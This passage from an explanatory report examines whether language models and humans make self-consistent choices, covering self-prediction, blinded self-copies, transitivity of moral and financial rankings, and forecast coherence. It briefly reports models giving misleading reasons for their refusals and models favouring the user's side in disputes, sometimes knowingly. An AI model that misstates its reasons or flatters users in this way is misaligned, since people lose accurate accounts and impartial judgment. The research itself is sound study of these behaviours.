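The advice is a weaker test than the other results, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question. The other results show a weaker link between stated preferences and choices. To explain the lack of an effect in the tasks they chose, Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations with little effect on behaviour. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist with a multi-step task does depend on who receives the resulting donation, so the lack of an effect may be specific to those tasks.

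Some models also explained their refusals unreliably. They said that answering the reading questions would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that they refused because of the recipient.

Personality questionnaires are worse predictors of what models do. *The Personality Illusion* documents a mismatch between the traits that models report and the way they behave. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the questionnaires caused this mismatch. Even in people, broad traits such as agreeableness predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2, while answers about what someone intends to do in a specific situation correlate with their actions at about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of question, then tested them for risk-taking, honesty about confidence, giving in to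 others and unconscious bias.

When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Excluding the bias test, the average correlation was 0.40, with 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for giving in and 0.22 for risk-taking. Correlations for broad traits never exceeded 0.07. On the bias test the correlation was −0.59, so the models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in a given run went on to produce more of them. Correlations also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

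When a model answers questions about itself and is then tested in the same conversation, its answers can agree with its behaviour for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The questions came in opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever approach they had just considered. Their written answers could also influence what they did in the test. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the test in separate conversations, the agreement disappeared for most models. It held up best for bias, which training seems to fix firmly, and partly for honesty. It collapsed for giving in to others, because that behaviour wasn't consistent across conversations and models had no stable tendency to report.

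Giving a model a detailed persona made its self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but its behaviour did not change accordingly. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, likewise found that models can describe a persona convincingly and then depart from it in their decisions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that language models do, instead of human traits, but the answers of 25 models still did not predict their behaviour.

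### Asking a blinded copy

Making a fair decision often requires people to predict what they would have decided without knowing something, such as a job applicant's race. People are bad at this, and Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model are too.

Christian and Mazor wrote 65 scenarios in which someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a blinded version that mentioned neither. The blinded version shows exactly what the model would have decided without that information. They measured each decision by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows the average distance from the blinded decision, so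 a perfect self-prediction would score zero.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version given later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded decisions, and asking them directly to predict those decisions moved them furthest. Some of the instructions reduced the average preference for particular groups, but the models were often more likely to say yes overall than when they actually lacked the information.

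To predict these single decisions, a model has to work out what its network would do with different input, while the information it should ignore is still affecting its activations. The models that Binder and colleagues studied only had to run a question through their network as it stood, so their success at predicting single decisions may not carry over to this task.

Unlike a person, a model can try to avoid bias by removing the biasing details from a question and sending it to a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool for this. When they asked the models what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 percent of the time and Qwen 8 percent. GPT-4.1 never named the race or gender in its messages to the copy, but it sometimes revealed the gender with a pronoun. When they gave the models the copy's answer to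 a correctly redacted question, both nearly always followed it, and the significant biases disappeared.

The remedy worked less well in 60 disputes between the user and another person, such as an argument between flatmates about the washing-up. Without help, both models favoured whichever side the user was on. Christian and Mazor then showed them the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 percent of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76 percent of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, since they had seen an impartial verdict. But a model that leans towards the user may also find verdicts for the user more convincing, which could produce the same pattern without the model being aware of its bias.

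A model can get accurate information about its own behaviour by querying a copy of itself, even if it has no self-model. This isn't privileged access, because anyone who can run the model can ask the same question and get the same answer. The program that beat KataGo, for example, predicted KataGo's moves by running KataGo's network. An agent can also use a copy to check a change to itself without understanding its own workings. It makes the change in the copy, puts the copy in the situations that matter and sees what it does. The self-editing coding agents already work this way, and the method fails, for them as for other agents, in situations that nobody thought to test.

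## Whether a language model's choices fit one ranking

A language model that predicts its own choices badly could still make choices that are consistent with one another, as AlphaZero does without any model of itself. Researchers test this by asking a model to choose between many pairs of options or to give probabilities for related events. They then check whether a single ranking or set of beliefs could have produced all the answers. Language models do well on this test when choosing between investments, much worse when comparing moral wrongs, and often badly when making forecasts.

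### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of bad actions and asked which was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each action violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. One pair compared a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel with a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

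Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues wrote six versions of each pair, from serious wrongs to mild ones, and presented each version in both orders. That gives 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. The models had to answer "1" or "2" without reasoning first. A language model gives every possible word a probability before it produces one, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2".

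A model that picks the squirrel 80 percent of the time doesn't have a simple yes-or-no preference, so the researchers used three standards for whether choices count as transitive. The majority standard requires a single order of the principles in which the model picks the higher-ranked wrong in every pair at least 50 percent of the time. A stricter standard raises this to 90 percent. The mixture standard lets the model choose at random among several orders, provided that each order is transitive and the model uses the same mix of orders for every pair. The table applies the standards to three invented patterns of choice among wrongs A, B and C.

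| Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks A over C | Majority | Nine in ten | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

No mixture of orders could produce the second row. Every order in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, but the model picks A over C only half the time. The third row could come from three characters who take turns to answer, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so their majority choices form a cycle although each character is consistent.

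Of the 60 sets, 36 met the majority standard, 8 met the nine-in-ten standard and 13 fitted a mixture. GPT-5.2 did best: of its 12 sets, 10 met the majority standard, 6 met the nine-in-ten standard and 5 fitted a mixture. DeepSeek met the majority standard in 9 sets but the nine-in-ten standard in none, so its choices usually followed an order, but not consistently.

Only 0.24 percent of the possible ways to decide 21 pairs are transitive, so a model that decided each pair by coin toss would almost never pass. But a pass doesn't prove that a model weighed the wrongs. If the seven principles always appeared in the same order, a model that always picked the first situation would also pass, and reversing the order would reverse its ranking.

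Something close to that happened with Grok. In one version, it ranked running over the squirrel as the worst wrong and the bake sale as the mildest. With the situations swapped, the worst wrong was a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman. The bake sale rose to third worst, the squirrel fell to second mildest, and a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body ranked mildest.

Swapping the order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases across the five models, counting small changes such as two neighbouring principles trading places. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in three of its six versions and DeepSeek in one, while the other three models never did.

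Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research that did find people's moral judgments to be transitive. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, which allows for sampling error, but can measure a model's probabilities exactly. People's moral judgments also shift with the order of the options, and it isn't settled whether models' judgments shift more.

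### How averaging creates a ranking

Many evaluations of AI morality average a model's answers over different questions and orders. When Wasson and colleagues did this, four of the five models passed both the majority and the mixture standards, and their rankings were nearly identical. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do.

For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in its own 12 sets. None of Gemini's sets fitted a mixture, but its average did. Llama's choices did not fit a mixture even after averaging.

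Two made-up sets of choices show how this can happen. In the first, a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 40 percent. In the second, the figures are 40, 40 and 90 percent. The two sets are circular in opposite directions, and neither fits a mixture of rankings. Their average is 65 percent for each pair, which ranks A first, B second and C third. Averaging sets that each fit a mixture can never produce one that doesn't, because the average of several mixtures is itself a mixture.

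Averaging the two orders of the same question can be defended, because if a model leans towards whichever option comes first, averaging cancels the lean and leaves any underlying preference. Averaging over six versions is harder to defend, because a model may reasonably judge a cruel prank and a mild insult differently. As for the agreement at the extremes, the models may only have been tracking seriousness, since people had rated the examples of physical harm as more serious than the examples of disloyalty in every version.

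### Choices about money

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments, again without reasoning. Each option had only an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. When one investment had both a higher return and lower risk, the models always favoured it. Their choices were also highly transitive. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

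| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a clearly worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score of the twelve models. The transitivity scores come from averaging the two orders of each pair, which removes any bias towards the option listed first or second, but that bias can still affect the answer a user gets by asking once.

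The second column shows how strongly a model can favor one letter. Offered the same investment twice, Gemma and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always picked the same letter. This is harmless when the investments are identical, but it could decide the choice when they are nearly equal. For the last column, Buchanan and Foster added an option that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't affect the choice between those two. A score of 0.5 means that the odds between the original two changed by a factor of 3, and Gemma's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

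Llama's high scores in these two columns are less impressive than they look, because its preferences were the weakest of the twelve models, and a model that gave every option 50 percent would score 1 on both. Gemma's preferences were the strongest.

A simple formula describes most of the choices. It values an investment as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Compare a return of 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30 and a return of 4 percent with a standard deviation of 10. The riskier investment is worth more if β is below about 0.0068. Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.003, would take it, while Ministral 3 8B, with 0.011, would play safe. All twelve models disliked risk, but by different amounts, and for the seven open models the formula accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in how strongly they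 preferred one option.

Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four tasks, higher than that of people in similar experiments. Andrews adds that the test was fairly easy because it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

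The evidence above doesn't cover models that reason before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity. Models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't, which often failed basic requirements.

The researchers then looked closely at a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. Offered $5 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $100, it would work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. Its choices switched sharply once the gamble's average value exceeded the sure amount. People tend to misjudge the weight of small probabilities and to feel losses more than equal gains, but the model showed little sign of either. It was less sensible when it wasn't told a gamble's odds, strongly preferring a known 50 percent chance.

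Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning works here as a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A simpler explanation is that the model calculates the expected value of each gamble separately. If it does, its choices will agree with one another even though it never compares them or considers how it tends to choose. A pocket calculator is consistent for the same reason. No formula like expected value exists for weighing loyalty against liberty, so it is unclear whether reasoning would help as much in the moral test.

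### Betting against a forecaster

A similar check works for a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting at each model's odds.

In one case, a model gave a 40 percent chance to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise and 81.67 percent to a small move in either direction. The last figure should be the sum of the other two, which is 78.33 percent. A trader could therefore buy two tickets for 78.33 cents in total, one that pays $1 after a small fall and one that pays $1 after a small rise, and sell the model a third for 81.67 cents that pays $1 after either. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps about 3.3 cents. Divided across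 the three $1 tickets, that is a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar of bets. The arbitrage measure is the largest such guaranteed profit over all possible combinations of bets, and it is zero only if the probabilities are coherent.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the profit tenfold, which ignorance about the share can't explain.

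*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of news events in much the same way as Leela's chess evaluations were tested. It used ten kinds of check, such as whether the chances a model gives to an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. A model failed a check if its contradiction was at least as bad as giving 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 percent of the checks on opposites with questions from prediction markets. It failed 56 percent of the checks in which the second question reworded the first.

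People make such mistakes too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that both people and GPT-4 systematically violate the rules of probability. Judging the models fairly therefore requires asking people and models the same questions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which found large inconsistencies in the values that models place on goods, recommends this comparison.

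### One ranking, several or none

Inconsistent choices might mean that a model has no stable preferences, that the wording of the question affects its answers, or that it simulates several characters with different preferences.

Wording and the order of the options explain much of the inconsistency in models' choices, but not all of it. The order changed most of the moral rankings, and in the experiments by Tak and colleagues, a prompt telling a model to feel mild fear made it refuse every gamble. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Such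 cycles remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed, and they were too regular to be random errors around one ranking.

Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a parliament, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values. They fitted a statistical model that divides a language model's answers among up to five rankings, and it often predicted choices left out of the fitting better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied widely. In the runaway car scenario, one ranking, which favored protecting children and pregnant women, was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five.

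Chawla and colleagues show only that several rankings predict better than one, whereas the moral test by Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, and only 13 of 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. The two results therefore need not conflict. The moral test also assumes that the question doesn't affect which character the model answers as. If a question about a temple tends to bring out a devout character and a question about an ally tends to bring out a patriotic one, the answers could fail the test even though each character is consistent.

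Extra rankings don't necessarily represent different characters. It also took about three rankings to explain DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the populations of American cities, where values play no part. Denver, which is actually 19th, came third in two of these rankings, close to New York, and 41st in the main one. These differences look like confusion about Denver.

Andrews mentions a 2025 experiment in which models violated GARP more often when they had to act as, for example, an economist or a biotechnology expert. If switching between characters were the main cause of inconsistency, playing a single character should have made them more consistent. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, since a model may play its character inconsistently, but it makes assigning a role a less promising remedy.

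One formula predicts most of the choices models make between investments, so the claim that they have no stable preferences is too strong there. The claim is closer to true for moral wrongs, at least when models answer without reasoning. A language model's ranking, like AlphaZero's ranking of chess positions, can be good within one small domain but of little use for predicting what happens outside it.

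### Repairing a contradiction

If Omohundro's argument is right, a system that can inspect itself will find and remove its inconsistencies. The direct test would be to show a model two of its own conflicting answers, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether its later choices are more consistent. Several experiments come close to this, but in most of them something other than the model finds the contradiction or fixes it.

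Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ask for related forecasts both in separate conversations and in a single one. Consistency is easier in a single conversation because the model has access to its earlier answers. The reason may be trivial, since a model that has just written 60 percent for an event need only subtract to get 40 percent for its opposite.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, using invented proteins so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Without reasoning, the models broke Bayes' rule, which fixes how much each piece of evidence should change a probability. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When the problem had no exact solution, they came close by writing and running code. They did much better than o1-mini,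 but again they achieved coherence through calculations about the world, not by examining themselves.

Paleka and colleagues built a program that tries to correct inconsistent forecasts. It asks GPT-4o mini for forecasts on a question and a logically related one, finds the consistent pair of probabilities that a trader would use to bet against them, and replaces the original forecast with the matching probability from that pair. This made the forecasts more consistent on the kind of check the program used, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other kinds or more accurate.

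One repair can leave a model's answers inconsistent, even on the same kind of check. For example, the model might give a probability of 50 percent for a question, 60 percent for a paraphrase and 70 percent for a paraphrase of that. Repairing each answer by comparing it with the next changes the first to about 55 percent and the second to about 65 percent, so they still differ by ten points.

Training can produce coherence without any reflection by the model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude. Andrews cites work in which models trained on the outcomes of their forecasts also became more consistent, although nobody had rewarded consistency. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats a model's self-improvement as a search for answers that agree with one another. It links this search to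 greater accuracy and compares it with reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. But a procedure that rewards agreement between answers can work even if the model never represents those answers as its own.

A test of reflection would therefore need a control in which the model is given the same contradiction, presented as somebody else's. If it repaired that contradiction as well as its own, it would be showing skill at logic rather than self-knowledge. The test would also have to continue in new conversations, with questions the repair didn't mention. Grok might agree that harming an animal is worse than a bake sale, then reverse itself the next day because its weights haven't changed. To keep the repair, it would need a saved note or further training.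 In a system like this, reflection can lead to lasting coherence only if the system modifies itself or somebody makes the change for it.

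## Humans, who reflect on themselves and still choose inconsistently

People are the usual example of a mind that can examine itself and still be inconsistent, though experiments support this description only in part. People explain their decisions and sometimes regret them, but they know less about how they choose than they think. Their choices often conflict, yet are also often fairly coherent. And while they can't rewrite their brains as EURISKO rewrote its rules, they have some limited ways of changing how they will choose later.

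### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example of human inconsistency in the early 1950s. In a common version, a person chooses between gambles A and B, and separately between C and D. One of 100 numbered tickets then determines the prize.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
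| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, since both will probably pay nothing and D has the bigger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of u. Choosing A over B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10u, so u must be less than 1.1, but choosing D over C requires 0.10u > 0.11, so u must be more than 1.1.

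In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the foundations of expected utility theory, therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses Allais's example to clarify what Savage's axioms imply, without treating it as a reason to dismiss them.

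Someone who makes the Allais choices could rank the gambles A, B, D, C and stick to that ranking forever. Their preferences would be transitive but would fall short of the full coherence that expected utility theory describes.

### Circular choices among gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for circular preferences among five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a 1/24 higher chance of winning, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Tversky drew the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to see. People tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better odds between the first and the last, which made their preferences circular.

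Tversky studied eight students in detail, picked from 18 because they seemed likely to choose this way. The experiment therefore can't show how common such circles are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, also question whether such results show circular preferences at all. People often answer differently when they see the same pair again. A person's ranking might change from one moment to the next but be transitive at every moment, which is the mixture standard that Wasson and colleagues applied to language models. For any three gambles x, y and z, this standard requires

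P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

where P is how often the person makes each choice. Someone who always chose x over y and y over z, but never x over z, would score 2 and fail. A person whose majority choices form a circle can still pass.

Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence fits transitive preferences. But their standard is lenient, since a person who picked at random would also meet it. Their analysis weakens the case that people have circular preferences, but doesn't show that people have stable ones.

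### How consistently people divide a budget

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The relative price of points in the two accounts changed each time. The efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how nearly choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), averaged 0.881. On average, participants behaved like consistent people willing to waste about 12 percent of their budgets.

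Scores varied widely around the average. The median was 0.930, according to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers. A quarter of participants scored at least 0.998, while the bottom tenth scored 0.676 or less. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than young ones, and people on low incomes scored about 3 points lower than people on high incomes.

A high score doesn't mean that the choices are sensible. Someone who put every point into the same account each time would score a perfect 1, and 29 participants came close to doing this. That can mean accepting an even chance of 50 points when the other account offers an even chance of 100. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every decision with the accounts swapped, much as Fluri and colleagues mirrored chess positions. The swap should have made no difference, because the accounts were equally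 likely to pay. With these copies included, the average score fell to 0.733.

The scores seem to reflect more than skill at an unfamiliar computer task. Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation (0.141) higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Accounting for income in earlier years hardly changed the result. Managing more money could also give people practice at making consistent decisions, so this doesn't prove that consistency makes them richer.

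By this measure, people are less coherent than GPT-3.5 was in the easier test Andrews describes, but most are far from chaotic.

### Defending choices one did not make

Psychologists have repeatedly found people giving wrong explanations of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

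Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about why anyone would behave that way. In several of the experiments they review, observers who had only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants, so the participants showed no privileged access to the causes of their behaviour. Language models have a similar limitation when they predict their own tendencies.

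People can even defend a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. One said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. This effect is called choice blindness. Lindsey fooled Claude Opus 4.1 in a similar way, but only by altering its activations.

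These experiments involve minor choices between options that are identical or that people may barely remember. People may know their more important preferences better. Carlson, Yu and Crockett compared people's judgments of their own preferences with estimates based on their choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did with language models. The judgments correlated highly with the estimates, even when people made the judgments before choosing. The study did not compare them with outsiders' judgments, so it shows accurate self-description but not privileged access.

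Researchers still disagree about whether people can observe how they choose. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* notes that doubts about introspection have encouraged policies that change how options are presented instead of helping people choose better. It also cites evidence against those doubts, such as the finding that people are often more confident in their better choices.

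### Failing to foresee one's own next move

The professor escaped the simplest money pump by working backwards through the dean's offers and predicting each later choice. In *Noisy Foresight* (2022, since published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*), Chakraborty and Kendall tested whether people can do this when the only choices to predict are their own. Participants decided how much of a dollar to leave in an uncertain investment. They then learned how it had performed and chose whether to withdraw.

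Suppose, with invented figures, that a dollar invested is equally likely to grow to $1.60 or to do badly. If it does badly, the investor can withdraw 80 cents or stay in and end up with 20 cents. An investor who will withdraw should value the investment at

0.5 × 1.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = $1.20

Raising the 20 cents to 60 cents should make no difference to an investor who will never accept either amount. But an investor who expects to stay in by mistake a quarter of the time values the bad outcome at 65 cents when the amount is 20 cents and at 75 cents when it is 60, and so may invest more when it is 60.

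According to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, about 60 percent of participants changed their investment in response to a number that should have been irrelevant. They almost always chose correctly when it was time to withdraw. Yet even after seeing this over 20 or more rounds, they hardly learned to take it into account when investing.

In the model that best explains these results, people act as if they might make mistakes later, and they also give too little weight to future payoffs. According to *Noisy Foresight*, they expect more mistakes when their later options are closer in value. Participants therefore underestimated how well they would choose later, while Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent can make the opposite error.

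An observer who had watched the first few rounds could have predicted participants' later withdrawals more accurately than the participants' own investments implied. But the researchers used the size of the investments to infer what participants expected. Some participants might have predicted their withdrawals correctly if asked, but failed to use that knowledge when investing.

### Showing people their contradictions

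Savage is the best-known example of a person using reflection to repair an inconsistency. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, recounts how Savage violated his own theory when he first saw Allais's problem, then convinced himself that this had been an error. He kept his choice of A over B and changed the other from D to C. This is self-assessment, although Allais exposed the problem. Savage's original two choices conflicted under the sure-thing principle, but the principle doesn't determine which one to change.

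Most people in similar experiments were harder to persuade. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave people who had broken Savage's axiom an argument for following it, and gave the others an argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. The experiment had only 29 participants, and no money was at stake, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites more recent research with the same result.

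Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment with 110 people, mostly students, in which real money depended on every stage. Participants first decided, for each of six rules, whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between gambles designed to tempt them to break the rules. Finally, a computer showed them each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, reject the rule, do both or do neither.

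About 85 percent of participants accepted each rule, while about 10 percent accepted rules that required the opposite. For example, the opposite of transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Despite accepting the real rules, participants often broke them. The table shows what they did when they saw the conflict.

| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Left alone | Rejected the rule | Changed choices to fit |
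|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | The best of three options is still the best after one of the others is removed | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Consistency | The same question always gets the same answer | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Branch independence | Replacing an outcome that both gambles share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
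| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change the choice | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | A gamble with a better chance of exceeding any given amount wins | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six | | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |

The rest made some other change, such as switching to choices that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes that people wanted to correct. When participants had accepted and broken one of the opposite rules, they changed their choices to fit it only 20 percent of the time and rejected it 35 percent of the time, so they were not simply obeying whatever rule appeared on the screen.

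Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this conclusion doesn't hold for every rule. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which participants were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effect was smaller. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated rules even after an explanation.

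The lack of a clear difference for consistency may only reflect too little data. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 79 percent of violations, but there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare. The evidence on independence counts more strongly against Nielsen and Rehbeck's interpretation. In their online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of violations, the same share as for its opposite.

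That online experiment also used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to measure how carefully people think. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and rejected the rule in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores did so in 27 and 30 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. More reflective people were thus no more likely to change their choices to fit the rule, although the puzzles measure only one aspect of reflection.

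Another possibility is that people break some rules for reasons they endorse. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example involving regret:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 percent, so the first gamble is better under the dominance rule. But in the last column, someone who chose the first gamble gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 percent of people chose the second gamble.

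Someone who wants to avoid regret might treat "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have had €30" as different outcomes. If Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart allows this, the apparent mistake could be a coherent choice.

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to test such reasons more fairly. They left out the implausible opposite rules, because these might have made the real ones look better, and laid out many of the gambles so that participants could see what they might regret. Participants could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant corrected it and ended up accepting the rule, and intentional if the participant kept it and rejected the rule. About 70 percent of the violations they could classify were intentional, and the rest were mistakes.

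The researchers used different gambles and rules and classified people's responses differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Together, the experiments suggest that people often welcome help correcting simple contradictions but don't accept expected utility theory as a whole. In all of them, the researchers found the contradictions, whereas Omohundro's argument requires a system to find its own. The researchers also didn't test whether people who corrected one choice made more consistent choices later.

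### Changing one's own later choices

People can influence their later choices in several ways, including commitment devices, which make a tempting option more expensive or impossible. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested one with a bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They offered 710 randomly chosen current or former customers a savings account that restricted withdrawals until a date or target the customer set, and 202 opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group.

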